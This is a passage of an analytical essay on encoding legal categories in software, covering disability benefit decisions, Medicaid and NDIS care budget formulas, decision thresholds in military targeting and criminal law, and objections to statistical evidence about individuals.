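State offices make the first decision on a claim, and claimants who lose can eventually appeal to one of SSA's administrative law judges. GAO studied about 3.3 million decisions by these judges from 2007 to 2015. It estimated how often different judges would grant the same typical claim, controlling for factors such as the claimant's age and main impairment. A judge at the 5th percentile of generosity would grant it 42% of the time, and one at the 95th percentile would grant it 88% of the time.

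If those two judges both decided the same 100 typical claims, they would disagree about at least 46 of them. Even if the generous judge granted every claim that the strict one did, their Cohen's kappa would be only 0.18. Most pairs of judges differ less. The gap between judges at the 25th and 75th percentiles was 20 percentage points.

GAO had no data on how severe each impairment was, so some of the gap between judges could come from differences in their caseloads. But SSA generally assigns cases to judges at random, so caseloads are unlikely to explain much of the gap. SSA officials said the variation was unsurprising because appeals are often not clear-cut and judges decide independently. Appeals are a skewed sample of claims, as Schauer observed of court cases in general, so the figures do not show that examiners disagree this much about ordinary claims.

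The tables had been in force for almost 30 years when the study period began, yet judges were still inconsistent, probably because they can reach different findings about a claimant's capacity before they consult a table. The gap narrowed from 50 percentage points in 2007 to 45 in 2015, and officials credited better training and quality checks, but GAO could not establish that the change was statistically significant.

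Less is known about the state examiners. The National Academy of Social Insurance notes that SSA's reviews generally find the examiners' decisions to grant benefits highly accurate. But reviewers see only the file the examiner assembled, so they cannot detect evidence the examiner never requested. The Academy also estimates that 48% of initial refusals that claimants appeal end in a grant. This figure does not measure the examiners' error rate, because people with stronger claims may be more likely to appeal, and a claimant's health or evidence may change in the meantime.

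### What the agency's software does

The tools that SSA has described select claims for attention, find evidence or check draft decisions, but none of them formally decides whether someone is disabled.

| Tool | What it does |
|---|---|
| Quick Disability Determinations | Picks out new claims that are likely to succeed |
| PATH | Picks out appeals that are likely to succeed |
| IMAGEN | Finds relevant information in medical records |
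| Insight | Flags possible faults in hearing decisions |
| Continuing review model | Picks out recipients whose health has probably improved |

Quick Disability Determinations, one of the older models, scores application forms using data from millions of earlier claims. According to the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, it selects claims where approval is highly likely and medical evidence is readily available. The model and a similar fast track for very serious conditions allow the agency to approve some claims in days instead of months.

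A false positive does little harm, because an examiner still decides the claim. A false negative means a longer wait. People with poor access to health care may be more likely to face that wait, since they are less likely to have evidence ready. Most of the selected claims involve cancer. An outside review that SSA commissioned found that Black and Hispanic people were underrepresented among the claimants selected, but it did not settle whether the model was biased. A low score does not mean that a person can work, because the model partly measures how easy a claim is to prove.

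IMAGEN (Intelligent Medical Language Analysis Generation) turns the text of medical records into searchable data and shows examiners the passages that seem relevant. One person's file can exceed 1,000 pages, and one study estimated that half of such material repeats notes from earlier visits. Some state examiners use IMAGEN for new claims, first-level appeals and reviews of people already receiving benefits.

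SSA has also described IMAGEN as a foundation for "machine-based decisional guidance", which would go further than search. SSA tells staff to treat the output as a starting point and holds them responsible for its accuracy. But search results can influence a decision without recommending one. The National Academy of Social Insurance warns that if a tool highlights only evidence in favour of a claim, an examiner may take the absence of highlights as a reason to refuse it. If a claimant has few records, the examiner could mistake the lack of evidence for a sign of good health.

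Insight compares the text of hearing decisions with SSA's requirements and alerts staff to possible errors or inconsistencies. It could flag a decision in which the judge found a claimant unable to stand for long and then named a job that involves standing all day. But it cannot check whether the finding about standing was right, so two judges could reach opposite conclusions about the same person without either decision being flagged.

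The Academy's report recommends that SSA never use AI as the final authority for refusing benefits. It suggests that the agency instead use AI to find claims that examiners would wrongly refuse, and spend any time saved on people whose claims are complex or poorly documented.

### Faster decisions since 2025

The agency has become faster since the Academy's April 2025 report. Ortis, the SSA official in charge of disability decisions, writes in a 2026 letter, *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*, that initial decisions arrive 40 days sooner than in January 2025. Examiners complete 13% more cases a week, and judges nearly 20% more a day. Ortis does not attribute these gains to AI, but does mention more than 150,000 cases expedited under a programme called Disability Examiner Decisional Authority.

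Medical records are also arriving faster. *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing* (Robles, 2026) quotes an official as saying that SSA can now obtain complete, structured records "within seconds or minutes". The structured format should help software as well as examiners, because around 80% of medical records are unstructured, according to the Academy's report. Only claimants whose doctors take part in the exchange will benefit.

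Researchers interviewed 52 lawyers and other specialists who help claimants, and repeatedly heard that access had worsened in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's coverage of their report, *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026). Both this account and the agency's may be right, because the agency's figures cover claims it has decided and don't count people who gave up before applying. The interviews do not measure how common the problems were.

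There is much less evidence about accuracy than about speed. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Using artificial intelligence to support disability claim processing* describes a federal investment of about $2 million in IMAGEN and a related system. It lists more accurate decisions among the expected benefits but reports no measured improvement. The Academy's report gives no accuracy figure for IMAGEN either. Past outcomes would be a weak benchmark for the tool's effect on decisions, because they depended heavily on which judge heard the case.

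Doctors' use of AI is creating another problem for SSA. The National Academies' agenda for the April 2026 workshop included how the agency could recognise medical records that AI had created or altered, and what AI might leave out of them. A patient may mention having to lie down for an hour after washing the dishes. If the doctor's software summarises this as "reports fatigue", neither IMAGEN nor an examiner will see the fact most relevant to the patient's capacity for work in the file.

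## Care needs converted into hours and budgets

Social Security's disability test has a yes-or-no result. A programme that pays for care at home also has to decide how much help each person gets, so need becomes a matter of degree. One person who qualifies may need help showering each morning, while another can't safely be left alone at night.

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which had 774,456 participants in March 2026, assesses eligibility and need separately. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), a briefing for legislators, explains that people qualify if an impairment substantially reduces their functional capacity, roughly what they can do in daily life. A needs assessment then determines how much support the scheme pays for.

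Need is also open-textured. Someone who can't get out of bed alone plainly needs a carer in the morning. Whether someone needs a carer to go to choir practice depends on what kind of life lawmakers want the programme to support, and on how much help relatives should give. An assessor can't settle either question by measuring the person more carefully.

### From answers to hours

Agencies usually start with a standard questionnaire, which an assessor fills in after talking to the person. Suppose the assessor scores how much help the person needs with eating, dressing, using the toilet and moving around, each from 0 to 3. A program adds up the scores and puts the person in a group, for which the agency has set a number of care hours.

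| Total score | Group | Hours of care a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Low | 10 |
| 5–8 | Medium | 25 |
| 9–12 | High | 40 |

A person who scores 8 gets 25 hours, which at $30 an hour costs $39,000 a year. One more point for dressing would raise this to 40 hours and $62,400. The same extra point would not change the hours or budget of someone who scores 6. Other systems skip the groups and multiply each answer by a weight, as the park camera does. This avoids the jumps but makes the result harder to work out by hand.

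The answers may show that the high group needs more care than the medium group, but not that it needs 40 hours rather than 50. Somebody has to choose that figure, perhaps by timing carers at work, looking at past spending or dividing up the money available.

When the final number is too low, the fault may lie in the formula, in how someone applied it, or in the questionnaire.

| Fault | Example | What a person needs in order to contest it |
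|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | It allows for one carer per lift when safe lifting takes two | The weights and the evidence behind them |
| Right formula, wrongly applied | The software ignores a recorded answer | Their own answers and the calculation |
| No item for the need | Nobody asks about seizures at night | A way to bring in other evidence |

### Arkansas

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received through Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. A nurse visited, asked questions and used professional judgment. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services began using an algorithm to set the hours. The algorithm, called Resource Utilization Groups, sorts people by how much care they are likely to use. Nurses still asked the questions, but could no longer add hours for something they had noticed.

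The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018) that the algorithm used about 60 of the recorded symptoms and conditions to choose each person's group. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

The state had a serious reason for wanting one standard instead of many nurses' opinions. Two nurses could give different hours to people with the same needs, and neither client would find out. When money is limited, extra hours from a generous nurse may also leave fewer for a strict nurse's clients. But a common standard can still consistently set hours too low.

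Lecher reported two errors discovered during the litigation. The company that implemented the system had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes problems. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. In both cases the company misapplied the formula, and recipients could not have discovered the error by rereading their own answers.

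Kevin De Liban, a lawyer for the recipients, found a different fault. One question asked about foot problems, and an assessor had recorded none for a person whose foot had been amputated. The answer was literally correct and the software processed it correctly, but the question did not cover amputation. A nurse setting the hours directly would hardly have ignored the missing foot.

Recipients challenged the cuts in federal and state courts. Judge Marshall's order in a federal case named two of them: Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, who has Alzheimer's disease. In the state case, Ledgerwood and others alleged that the new system had cut their hours by 43% on average and left them without enough care. A trial court temporarily blocked the state from applying the system to them, finding they were likely to win. The state's Supreme Court upheld that order in November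 2017, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017).

In May 2018 the trial judge struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm, because the department had not given the public proper notice. The ruling ended the system, but the judge did not decide how many hours anyone needed. Because such a case depends on notice, its outcome does not show whether the formula was good.

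With the replacement system, introduced in 2019, the problem shifted from how many hours of care people were given to whether they qualified at all. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by lawyers for the recipients, reports that the new system found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. For many of them, the cuts took effect before they could appeal. Someone receiving 56 hours of care a week might have lost 24 of them through a mistake under the earlier algorithm, but would lose all of them if wrongly found ineligible.

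### Idaho

The main legal question in Idaho was whether people can contest a budget figure that nobody has explained to them. The state's Medicaid programme for adults with developmental disabilities gives each person a yearly budget, and the services in their plan cannot cost more than that unless the person appeals. In July 2011 the state changed the weights, variables and constant in its budget formula, according to a summary of the case by the legal research service Midpage (2015). Many budgets fell, and the notices gave only the new amount.

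An invented example shows what such a notice leaves out. Suppose the old formula was:

budget = $12,000 + ($600 × care score) + $5,000 if the person needs supervision at night

A person with a care score of 30 who needs supervision at night gets $35,000. The state then lowers the constant to $9,000 and the weight to $500, and drops the variable for night supervision. The same person now gets $24,000, or 31% less, although their needs haven't changed. From the new total alone, they can't tell whether the assessor recorded different answers, the software made a mistake or the state changed the formula, so they don't know what kind of expert to bring to the hearing.

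The plaintiffs complained of cuts of up to 42%, Courthouse News reported. According to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the department argued that calculating a lower budget did not trigger the right to a hearing under Medicaid law or deprive anyone of property under the Constitution. Although the calculation did not itself withdraw a service, it capped what each person's plan could contain, so a lower figure could force them to give up care. The federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the department from reducing budgets without proper notice.

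The department had also proposed a fuller notice, which listed factors that might have affected a budget. Lynn Winmill, the trial judge, rejected it in 2014, writing that it "does not explain which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget" (quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts*, 2014). A list of possible factors does not help participants contest their budgets.

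By 2016 the case concerned both the notices and the formula. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016) records a claim that the method improperly reduced help for some people. Winmill held that the department "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights", as quoted in the ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. Richard Eppink, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, later said that the state had thrown out about two-thirds of the historical records it was using to build the formula because they were incomplete or contained errors. A clear notice might have exposed this problem sooner, but it would not have fixed a formula built that way.

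The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* describes several remedies in the settlement. Participants can copy the assessor's completed scoring book and check it for wrong answers. Budget notices must explain changes better. A written health and safety standard sets out what someone must show to get a higher budget, which could help people whose needs the questionnaire misses. But progress has been slow. The lawsuit began in 2012, and the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that in 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside official, to speed things up.

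Piotrowski, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told Courthouse News that the underlying problem was a growing population and a budget that did not grow with it. If a state has $100 million for 4,000 people, the average budget is $25,000. With 5,000 people, the average falls to $20,000, even if everyone's needs stay the same. No formula can avoid this, and a formula is arguably a fairer way to share out the shortage than letting each assessor decide. But if a notice presents the lower figure as the person's assessed need, it leads them to dispute the assessment when the cut was due to a lack of money.

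### Why Australia is changing its method

Australia has the same two reasons for standardising, on a much larger scale. The NDIS pays out more than $50 billion a year, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026). Spending grew by 22% in 2022–23 and by 11.3% in the year to March 2026. In January 2026, the national and state governments agreed to reduce growth to 5–6% or lower.

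The other reason is inconsistency. Under the existing method, staff consider each support separately. They ask, among other things, whether it will help the person pursue their goals, whether it is good value for money and what families can reasonably provide. Two planners can apply these standards differently to similar people. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) attributes inconsistent decisions and a growing number of disputes to the lack of a standard way to record what people need.

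More evidence has not solved this, partly because staff can't read it all. Rebecca Falkingham, then head of the agency that runs the scheme, told a Senate hearing in February 2025 that "my staff can't read the 280-page reports that they get". Common Ground Disability quotes the remark in *I Cannot With This I-CAN Plan*, an article critical of the new method. If staff actually use it, a short assessment could serve participants better than a long report they don't finish.

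### The new assessment and budget

In 2025 the agency chose a questionnaire called the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs (I-CAN), which the government had planned to start using in mid-2026. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's August 2026 consultation paper, *New Framework Planning Rules*, now gives April 2027 as the start date for adults and December 2030 as the date by which everyone should have moved to I-CAN. Until then, participants keep plans made under the existing method.

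Under the new method, an accredited assessor from the agency will work through a modified version of I-CAN with the participant, recording how much support they need and how often. The tool covers 12 domains, including mobility, self-care, communication and mental health. A second questionnaire covers circumstances such as housing and unpaid help from family. The assessor can add any of 23 targeted assessments if, for example, someone may need a wheelchair or help with epilepsy. Most of these draw on reports from health professionals.

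The budget method then converts the results into money in a different way for each of 18 categories of support.

| Support | How the agency sets the amount |
|---|---|
| Help at home | Hours calculated from assessed needs, less an offset for unpaid help |
| Support in the community | A default amount for those who are eligible |
| Behaviour support | Set funding levels |
| Manual wheelchair | Possibly a set market price |
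| Complex home modifications | Quotes |

Most categories also have an adjustment for people in remote places. Eight of the 18 categories go into a flexible budget, which participants can mostly divide among supports as they like. If the formula allows too little for therapy and too much for help at home, a participant can move money from one to the other. This can make up for some errors in the formula, but not for a total that is too low.

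The targeted assessments, along with catch-all items such as "other physical health", make the questionnaire less likely to miss a need. But the default amount for community support is meant to replace staff discretion, so the report may record an unusual reason for needing more support without changing the budget.

The August paper postponed the details of the calculations until later in 2026, after more testing, so nobody outside government can yet check whether the formula is wrong. Participants had already asked for these details. In an earlier consultation, summarised in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New framework planning* (2026), people said they did not understand how I-CAN scores would affect budgets.

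The August paper calls the assessment method "independently validated". Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, reports that the algorithm for determining funding has not been validated. Both could be right, since the first claim is about the questionnaire and the second is about the conversion of scores into funding. The agency is running mock assessments with participants to find out whether the funding amounts are appropriate. This is the right test, but the agency has to compare the amounts with an independent judgment of what each person needs.

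### What staff and the tribunal can change

The agency has promised on the NDIS website that trained staff, not automated systems, will approve plans, but those staff have limited discretion over the amount. Section 32K of the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Act 2013* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024) requires them to work out the total by applying the method in the rules to the assessment report. They can question the report and order a replacement assessment, but they have no general power to add money just because the result looks too low.

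Participants can ask for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which has the same powers as the original decision-maker and must follow the same rules. The Tribunal can decide under the existing method that a particular support is reasonable and necessary, but under the new one it will check whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether staff applied the budget method correctly.

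The tribunal can therefore correct mistakes staff made in applying the formula. If an assessment missed a need, the tribunal can order a new one, but this must use the same official tool and may raise or lower the assessed need. The tribunal must apply the formula even if the formula itself is wrong.

A law that Parliament passed on 19 August 2026 lets the minister reduce funding for whole types of support, and the minister plans to do so for community participation and for building skills. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists exceptions, including help with eating and dressing. People who need care around the clock can apply to have funding restored if a reduction threatens that care. The agency announced in *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) that some budgets would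 fall over the following 12 months.

The minister responsible, Mark Butler, expected the changes to community support to lower average plan spending by 16%, from about $31,000 to $26,000, but nobody has found that participants need 16% less help. Parliament has openly made this a decision about money, which is at least easier to debate than a new constant in a formula.

The same law allows the agency to automate some decisions. The agency must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026). A week is hardly enough time to test a formula, though it is enough to read a description of one.

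A participant who thinks the budget formula is wrong would probably have to challenge the rules in court. One possible argument is based on the Act, which requires the minister to be satisfied that the rules "adequately take account of the variety of factors" that may affect a person's needs. To make it, the participant would need the calculations, results for many other people and an expert to analyse them. The Idaho plaintiffs needed four years to get a ruling against their state's formula.

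## Doubt, error rates and decision thresholds

A care programme can vary the hours of care it gives someone, but an army either attacks a person or does not, and a court either convicts or acquits. The people making these decisions are rarely certain, so each area of law has rules about doubt. Software needs a threshold, which is more exact than those rules.

### Legal rules on doubt

Under Additional Protocol I, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider them one. A similar presumption covers houses, schools and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Read literally, these rules would prohibit an attack if there were any doubt at all. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that states have never fought that way, and that neither the treaty nor the ICRC's commentary specifies how much doubt rules out an attack. Schmitt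 (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, reports that academics and military lawyers at a workshop took much the same view, holding that attackers do not need absolute certainty and that how much they need depends on the circumstances.

Some states that joined the treaty have softened the rule. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the West Point law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts note that the United Kingdom applies it only to "substantial doubt". Norway's manual weighs the doubt against the consequences of not attacking. The treaty also covers only wars between states, so the ICRC's *Civilian person* includes the rule in its definition of a civilian for those wars but not for wars against armed groups. Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether unwritten customary law contains the rule.

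The United States has not joined the treaty, and its manual used to deny that such a presumption existed. The Department of Defense feared that a presumption would demand more certainty than war allows and encourage enemies to hide among civilians. It reversed this position in 2023. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), commanders must now presume that a person is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. They may attack despite "some doubt" if they honestly believe the person is a lawful target and have taken feasible precautions to check. The manual rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof" and instead lists circumstances to consider, such as the time available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage.

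Nasu and Watts object that the treaty's rule applies only once an attacker has a doubt, while the manual's presumption applies from the start and could make soldiers hesitate. The practical difference may be small, since commanders can still act despite some doubt. The presumption matters most when an army knows nothing about a person, because it then protects that person.

In criminal law, doubt favours the accused. American juries can convict only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, and German judges only if they are convinced of it. If a post could have either a criminal or a lawful meaning, a German court must give convincing reasons for ruling out the lawful one before it convicts.

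A burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing or evenly balanced. Social Security claimants carry it through the first four of the five steps, and at the fifth the agency must show that there is other work they could do. An empty file therefore counts against a claimant, although it would protect a suspected fighter or a defendant. A classifier scores an empty file based on its training data, so someone has to add the legal default separately.

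None of these rules sets a probability for the category as a whole. Social Security comes closest, because the agency decides facts on the preponderance of the evidence, which means a fact must be more likely than not, or as lawyers often explain it, above 50%. But if a claim depends on two independent facts that are each 60% likely, the claimant has proved both, although the chance that both are true is 36%. The standards in war and criminal law describe a state of mind, such as honest belief or conviction, and the people who apply them rarely have the data to calculate a probability. A fixed number would also require a soldier under fire to be as certain as a planner who has a week to check the same house.

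Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, argues that armies can easily express doubt as a number and will have to do so if they use AI. They could, for instance, define 80% certainty as the absence of doubt, and vary the figure between situations. Vestner rules out figures below 50%, because doubt would then exceed certainty. Software does need a number, but 80% does not come from the treaty. It would also be odd to say that an attacker who expects to be wrong one time in five has no doubt.

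### The threshold formula

Decision theory offers a way to choose the number. Let *p* be the probability that a case falls under the category. Acting on the case is a mistake only if it falls outside the category, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive. Leaving it alone is a mistake only if it falls inside, so the expected cost of not acting is *p* × the cost of a false negative. Acting is better when the first amount is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

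act if *p* > cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

If a false positive has a loss of 9 and a false negative has a loss of 1, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. At a probability of 0.8, acting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and not acting has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so not acting is better. Only the ratio matters, so losses of 90 and 10 give the same threshold.

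We can also use the formula in reverse to find how bad a legal standard implies one error is relative to the other. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold for conviction is 10/11, or about 91%. "More likely than not" implies that both errors are equally bad, which is hard to accept for disability benefits if denying an income to someone who cannot work is worse than paying someone who can. If wrongly refusing a claim is nine times as bad as wrongly granting one, the agency should grant any claim with a probability above 10%. Vestner's minimum of 50% implies that an army may never treat failing to attack a legitimate target as worse than attacking a civilian.

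The formula assumes that the score is a calibrated probability, meaning that about 90% of the people who score 0.9 belong to the category. It also assumes that correct decisions do no harm and that all errors of the same kind are equally harmful, although attacking the wrong man in a crowded house is worse than attacking him in an empty field. Finally, it assumes that someone can compare the harm from the two kinds of error on one scale.

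It also assumes that there are only two options, while officials can often look for more evidence. Suppose a false positive carries a loss of 9, a false negative a loss of 1, and a further check that always reveals the truth a loss of 0.3. Checking is then better than deciding immediately whenever the probability is between 0.3 and about 0.97, so even a case that passes the 0.9 threshold may be worth checking. This fits the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

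The training data can't show how bad each kind of error is, because it records only what cases were like and how people labelled them. A legislature, an agency or a commander has to decide that. The American list of circumstances and the Norwegian manual both refer to the consequences of error, but leave commanders to decide how serious they are. A developer who keeps a default threshold of 0.5 has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that both kinds of error are equally bad.

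The law also limits when a state may weigh military burdens. As Wolf points out, a state cannot justify deliberately attacking civilian objects by arguing that sparing them would be too great a military burden. It may weigh such burdens when it decides which precautions are feasible.

### One classifier in three populations

A classifier's usefulness depends heavily on how common the category is. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of the true cases and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The table shows the results when an army, a platform and a benefits agency each use a classifier with these error rates.

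| | Armed group members | Unlawful posts | Eligible claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| True cases | 30,000 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 27,000 | 900 | 360 |
| Missed | 3,000 | 100 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,700 | 9,990 | 6 |
| Precision | 74% | 8% | 98% |

Precision is lowest for the posts because so few are unlawful. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of the lawful posts, but there are 999,000 of them, so it flags 9,990 lawful posts and 900 unlawful ones, a ratio of about 11 to 1. A platform that removed every flagged post would mostly remove lawful speech. The classifier could still help moderators, who would find 90% of the unlawful posts by reading 10,890 posts instead of a million.

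The benefits agency's classifier has the highest precision, and almost everyone the agency pays is eligible. But if the agency refuses everyone the classifier does not flag, it turns away 40 eligible people, or one in ten. Precision does not measure this error, because it is calculated only from the people the classifier flagged.

For the army, a flag means a 74% probability of membership, which is below the 0.9 threshold. A further check can raise that probability if it uses information the classifier did not have. Wolf's example is the reported check that a person on Lavender's list was a man. If half of the 9,700 wrongly flagged people were women, and all the members were men, this check would remove 4,850 mistakes and raise precision to 85%, leaving 4,850 civilian men on the list.

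A "false positive rate of 1%" can therefore mislead. Statisticians normally mean that the system flags 1% of the people outside the category, as this classifier does. In the examples, Wolf uses "rate of false positives" for the share of flagged people who are civilians, which here is 26%. An official who hears "1%" and assumes the second meaning will expect about 370 mistakes among the 36,700 people on the army's list, but the list contains 9,700.

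### What a lower threshold does

Wolf imagines a system that combines many features, where a person who shows all of them has a 99% probability of being a target. But members of an armed group vary, and only half of the actual targets show every feature. An army that requires every feature therefore misses the other half. If it lowers the requirement to 90% of the features, it finds more targets but also flags more civilians.

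The table shows the effect by applying Wolf's full match to the 30,000 members above. The figures for the partial match are invented and assume that it finds 80% of the members with 90% precision.

| | Full match | Partial match | People added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members flagged | 15,000 | 24,000 | 9,000 |
| Civilians flagged | 152 | 2,667 | 2,515 |
| Share who are members | 99% | 90% | 78% |

The threshold formula applies to each person, not to the list as a whole. At a threshold of 0.9, the army should not attack most of the 11,515 people it added, who have on average only a 78% probability of being members. The longer list is still 90% accurate overall because the rest of it is more accurate, and this overall figure obscures how weak the evidence against the added people is. Any mistakes caused by the reported lowering of Lavender's threshold would likewise have been concentrated among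 the people added as a result.

Wolf argues that an army's first precaution should be to measure what share of the people its targeting system flags are civilians. If the share is extremely high and human reviewers do not correct it, using the system may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which is unlawful. Below that level, the law requires an improvement only if it is feasible. For example, a slower method that halved the number of mistakes would spare 100 civilians per 1,000 people flagged if 20% of those flagged were civilians, but only 5 if 1% were. Wolf thinks the military disadvantage of the delay could be acceptable in the first case and too great in the second.

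The army also has to find the right person, and this step has its own threshold. Requiring a closer match from a facial recognition system leads to fewer mistaken identifications but more missed targets. If a name on the list has a 90% probability of belonging to a member, and the man the camera has found has a 95% probability of being the person named, then, assuming the two errors are independent, the chance that both the membership label and the facial match are correct is about 86%. An army that applies its 0.9 threshold only to the list would therefore attack on weaker evidence than it intended.

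### Doubt about facts and doubt about meaning

These calculations assume that the category has a settled meaning and that only the facts are in doubt. In an example from Schmitt and Schauss, someone carrying a weapon near a rebel camp is moving towards the camp. He may belong to the group, or he may be armed because the area is lawless. Watching him for longer or intercepting a message might settle the question, and until then a probability is a sensible way to express the doubt.

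Other doubts remain even when everyone knows the facts. Suppose an army is 99% sure that a man cooks for an armed group and does nothing else. On the American view, which Schmitt and Schauss share, the army may attack him if he is a member, but on the ICRC's view he is a civilian. Further surveillance could make the army 99.9% sure of what he does, but it wouldn't show which view is right.

A lawyer could also try to express this doubt as a number. If the two views seem equally likely to be correct, the lawyer might multiply 0.99 by 0.5 and conclude that the cook has about a 50% chance of being a lawful target. This would at least make the legal doubt count in the decision. But nobody can check the 0.5 against past outcomes, as they could check a classifier's scores. A misreading of the law also affects every cook the army attacks, rather than just one man as a factual mistake does.

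A trained classifier can mix the two kinds of doubt in one score. One post might score 0.6 because it could be a quotation and the classifier was not given the post it replies to. Another might score 0.6 because labellers who had all the relevant information disagreed about similar posts, as they did about which posts were punishable. A platform that sees only the score cannot tell whether it needs more context, as with the first post, or a decision about what the rule covers, as with the second.

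Courts treat doubt about the facts differently from doubt about what a law means. In German criminal law, the rule that doubt favours the accused covers only the first kind. A judge who is unsure what "inciting hatred" means cannot acquit for that reason, but has to interpret the statute and then apply it.

The presumption of civilian status gives little protection against a broad interpretation of who is a lawful target. If a government treats every member of an armed group as a lawful target, its commanders have no doubt about the group's cook, so the presumption does not help him. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. Current and former national security personnel also said the administration had broadened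 its categories of targets. Without the mapping, commanders may have more doubt about the facts. Broader categories can make them more certain that someone is a lawful target, but only because more people now count as targets.

### Statistical evidence about individuals

Some philosophers and lawyers object that even an accurate probability cannot by itself justify a finding about one person. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example in 1977. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, about whom nothing else is known. It is more likely than not (50.1%) that he did not pay, but most people think it would be wrong to make him pay damages. The organisers could use the same evidence to win against all thousand spectators, including the 499 who paid.

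A higher probability does not remove the problem. Suppose that 95 of the 100 men in a village fight for an armed group, and an army cannot tell which five do not. With the two errors weighted 9 and 1, the army may attack any of the men under the formula, and therefore all of them, although it knows that this would kill five civilians. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* notes that the American manual calls the mere fact that someone is a man of military age "speculative and insufficient". But that passage concerns a man about whom the army has no additional information. A reliable figure for the village would be additional information, so the manual does not clearly settle the case.

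One reply is that all evidence is statistical. Frederick Schauer argued in a 2003 book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, that evidence which seems to be about an individual also depends on generalisations. If witnesses of a certain kind are right 80% of the time, a court relies on that rate when it believes one of them, even if nobody has measured it. Refusing evidence with a well-measured accuracy of 95% while accepting evidence with an unmeasured accuracy of 80% could lead to more mistakes and, in war, more civilian deaths.

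Schauer's point shows that the objection cannot depend on a simple contrast between statistics and other evidence. In 2012 the philosopher David Enoch and two colleagues proposed a better distinction, which asks whether the evidence would probably have been different if the conclusion had been false. If the spectator had paid, a witness would probably not have reported seeing him climb the fence, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. Enoch and his colleagues also argued that relying on evidence like the attendance figures gives people no reason to obey the law, because their own conduct hardly affects such evidence.

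This argument applies strongly to targeting. A video of a man laying a mine exists because he laid it, but he would probably belong to a family chat group even if he had never fought. If an army attacks people for having such connections, staying out of the war does not protect them. A score could avoid this problem if its features recorded hostile conduct, so the objection is to certain features and not to scores in general.

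The objection is weaker when a mistake favours the person. Few people would complain if an agency granted a claim quickly because nearly all similar claims succeed. In the example of 1,000 claimants, 94% of the 634 people the classifier left unflagged were ineligible. An agency that refused them all for that reason would be right far more often than the preponderance standard requires. But the 40 eligible people among them would lose because their files resembled other people's, and some might have had evidence that the classifier never used. Similarly, in *Heckler v. Campbell*, the agency could use general figures for the number of jobs but needed individual evidence of what Campbell could do.

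## What is lost and gained when a legal category is encoded

Some critics think that encoding a legal category loses something that can't be restored by the greater accuracy that better evidence and a well-chosen threshold bring. They argue that software can't work out how an evaluative concept applies to new cases, and that encoding fixes meanings lawyers should be able to dispute and leaves people without reasons they can challenge. Defenders reply that encoding makes the law clearer, cheaper and more equal, and that human officials rarely decide as carefully as the critics imagine.

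### Evaluative concepts without a descriptive pattern

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell published what philosophers now call the shapelessness argument. Applied to the thick concept "hateful", it runs roughly as follows:

1. People who understand the concept can apply it to new cases, including cases unlike any they have met.
2. What hateful acts have in common is evaluative. In neutral terms, they are a jumble with no pattern.
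3. Someone who had only neutral descriptions would therefore have nothing to go on in a new case.
4. Software has only neutral descriptions, so it can't follow the concept into new cases.

McDowell argued against the idea that a thick concept is a neutral description with an attitude attached. The fourth step extends his argument to software.

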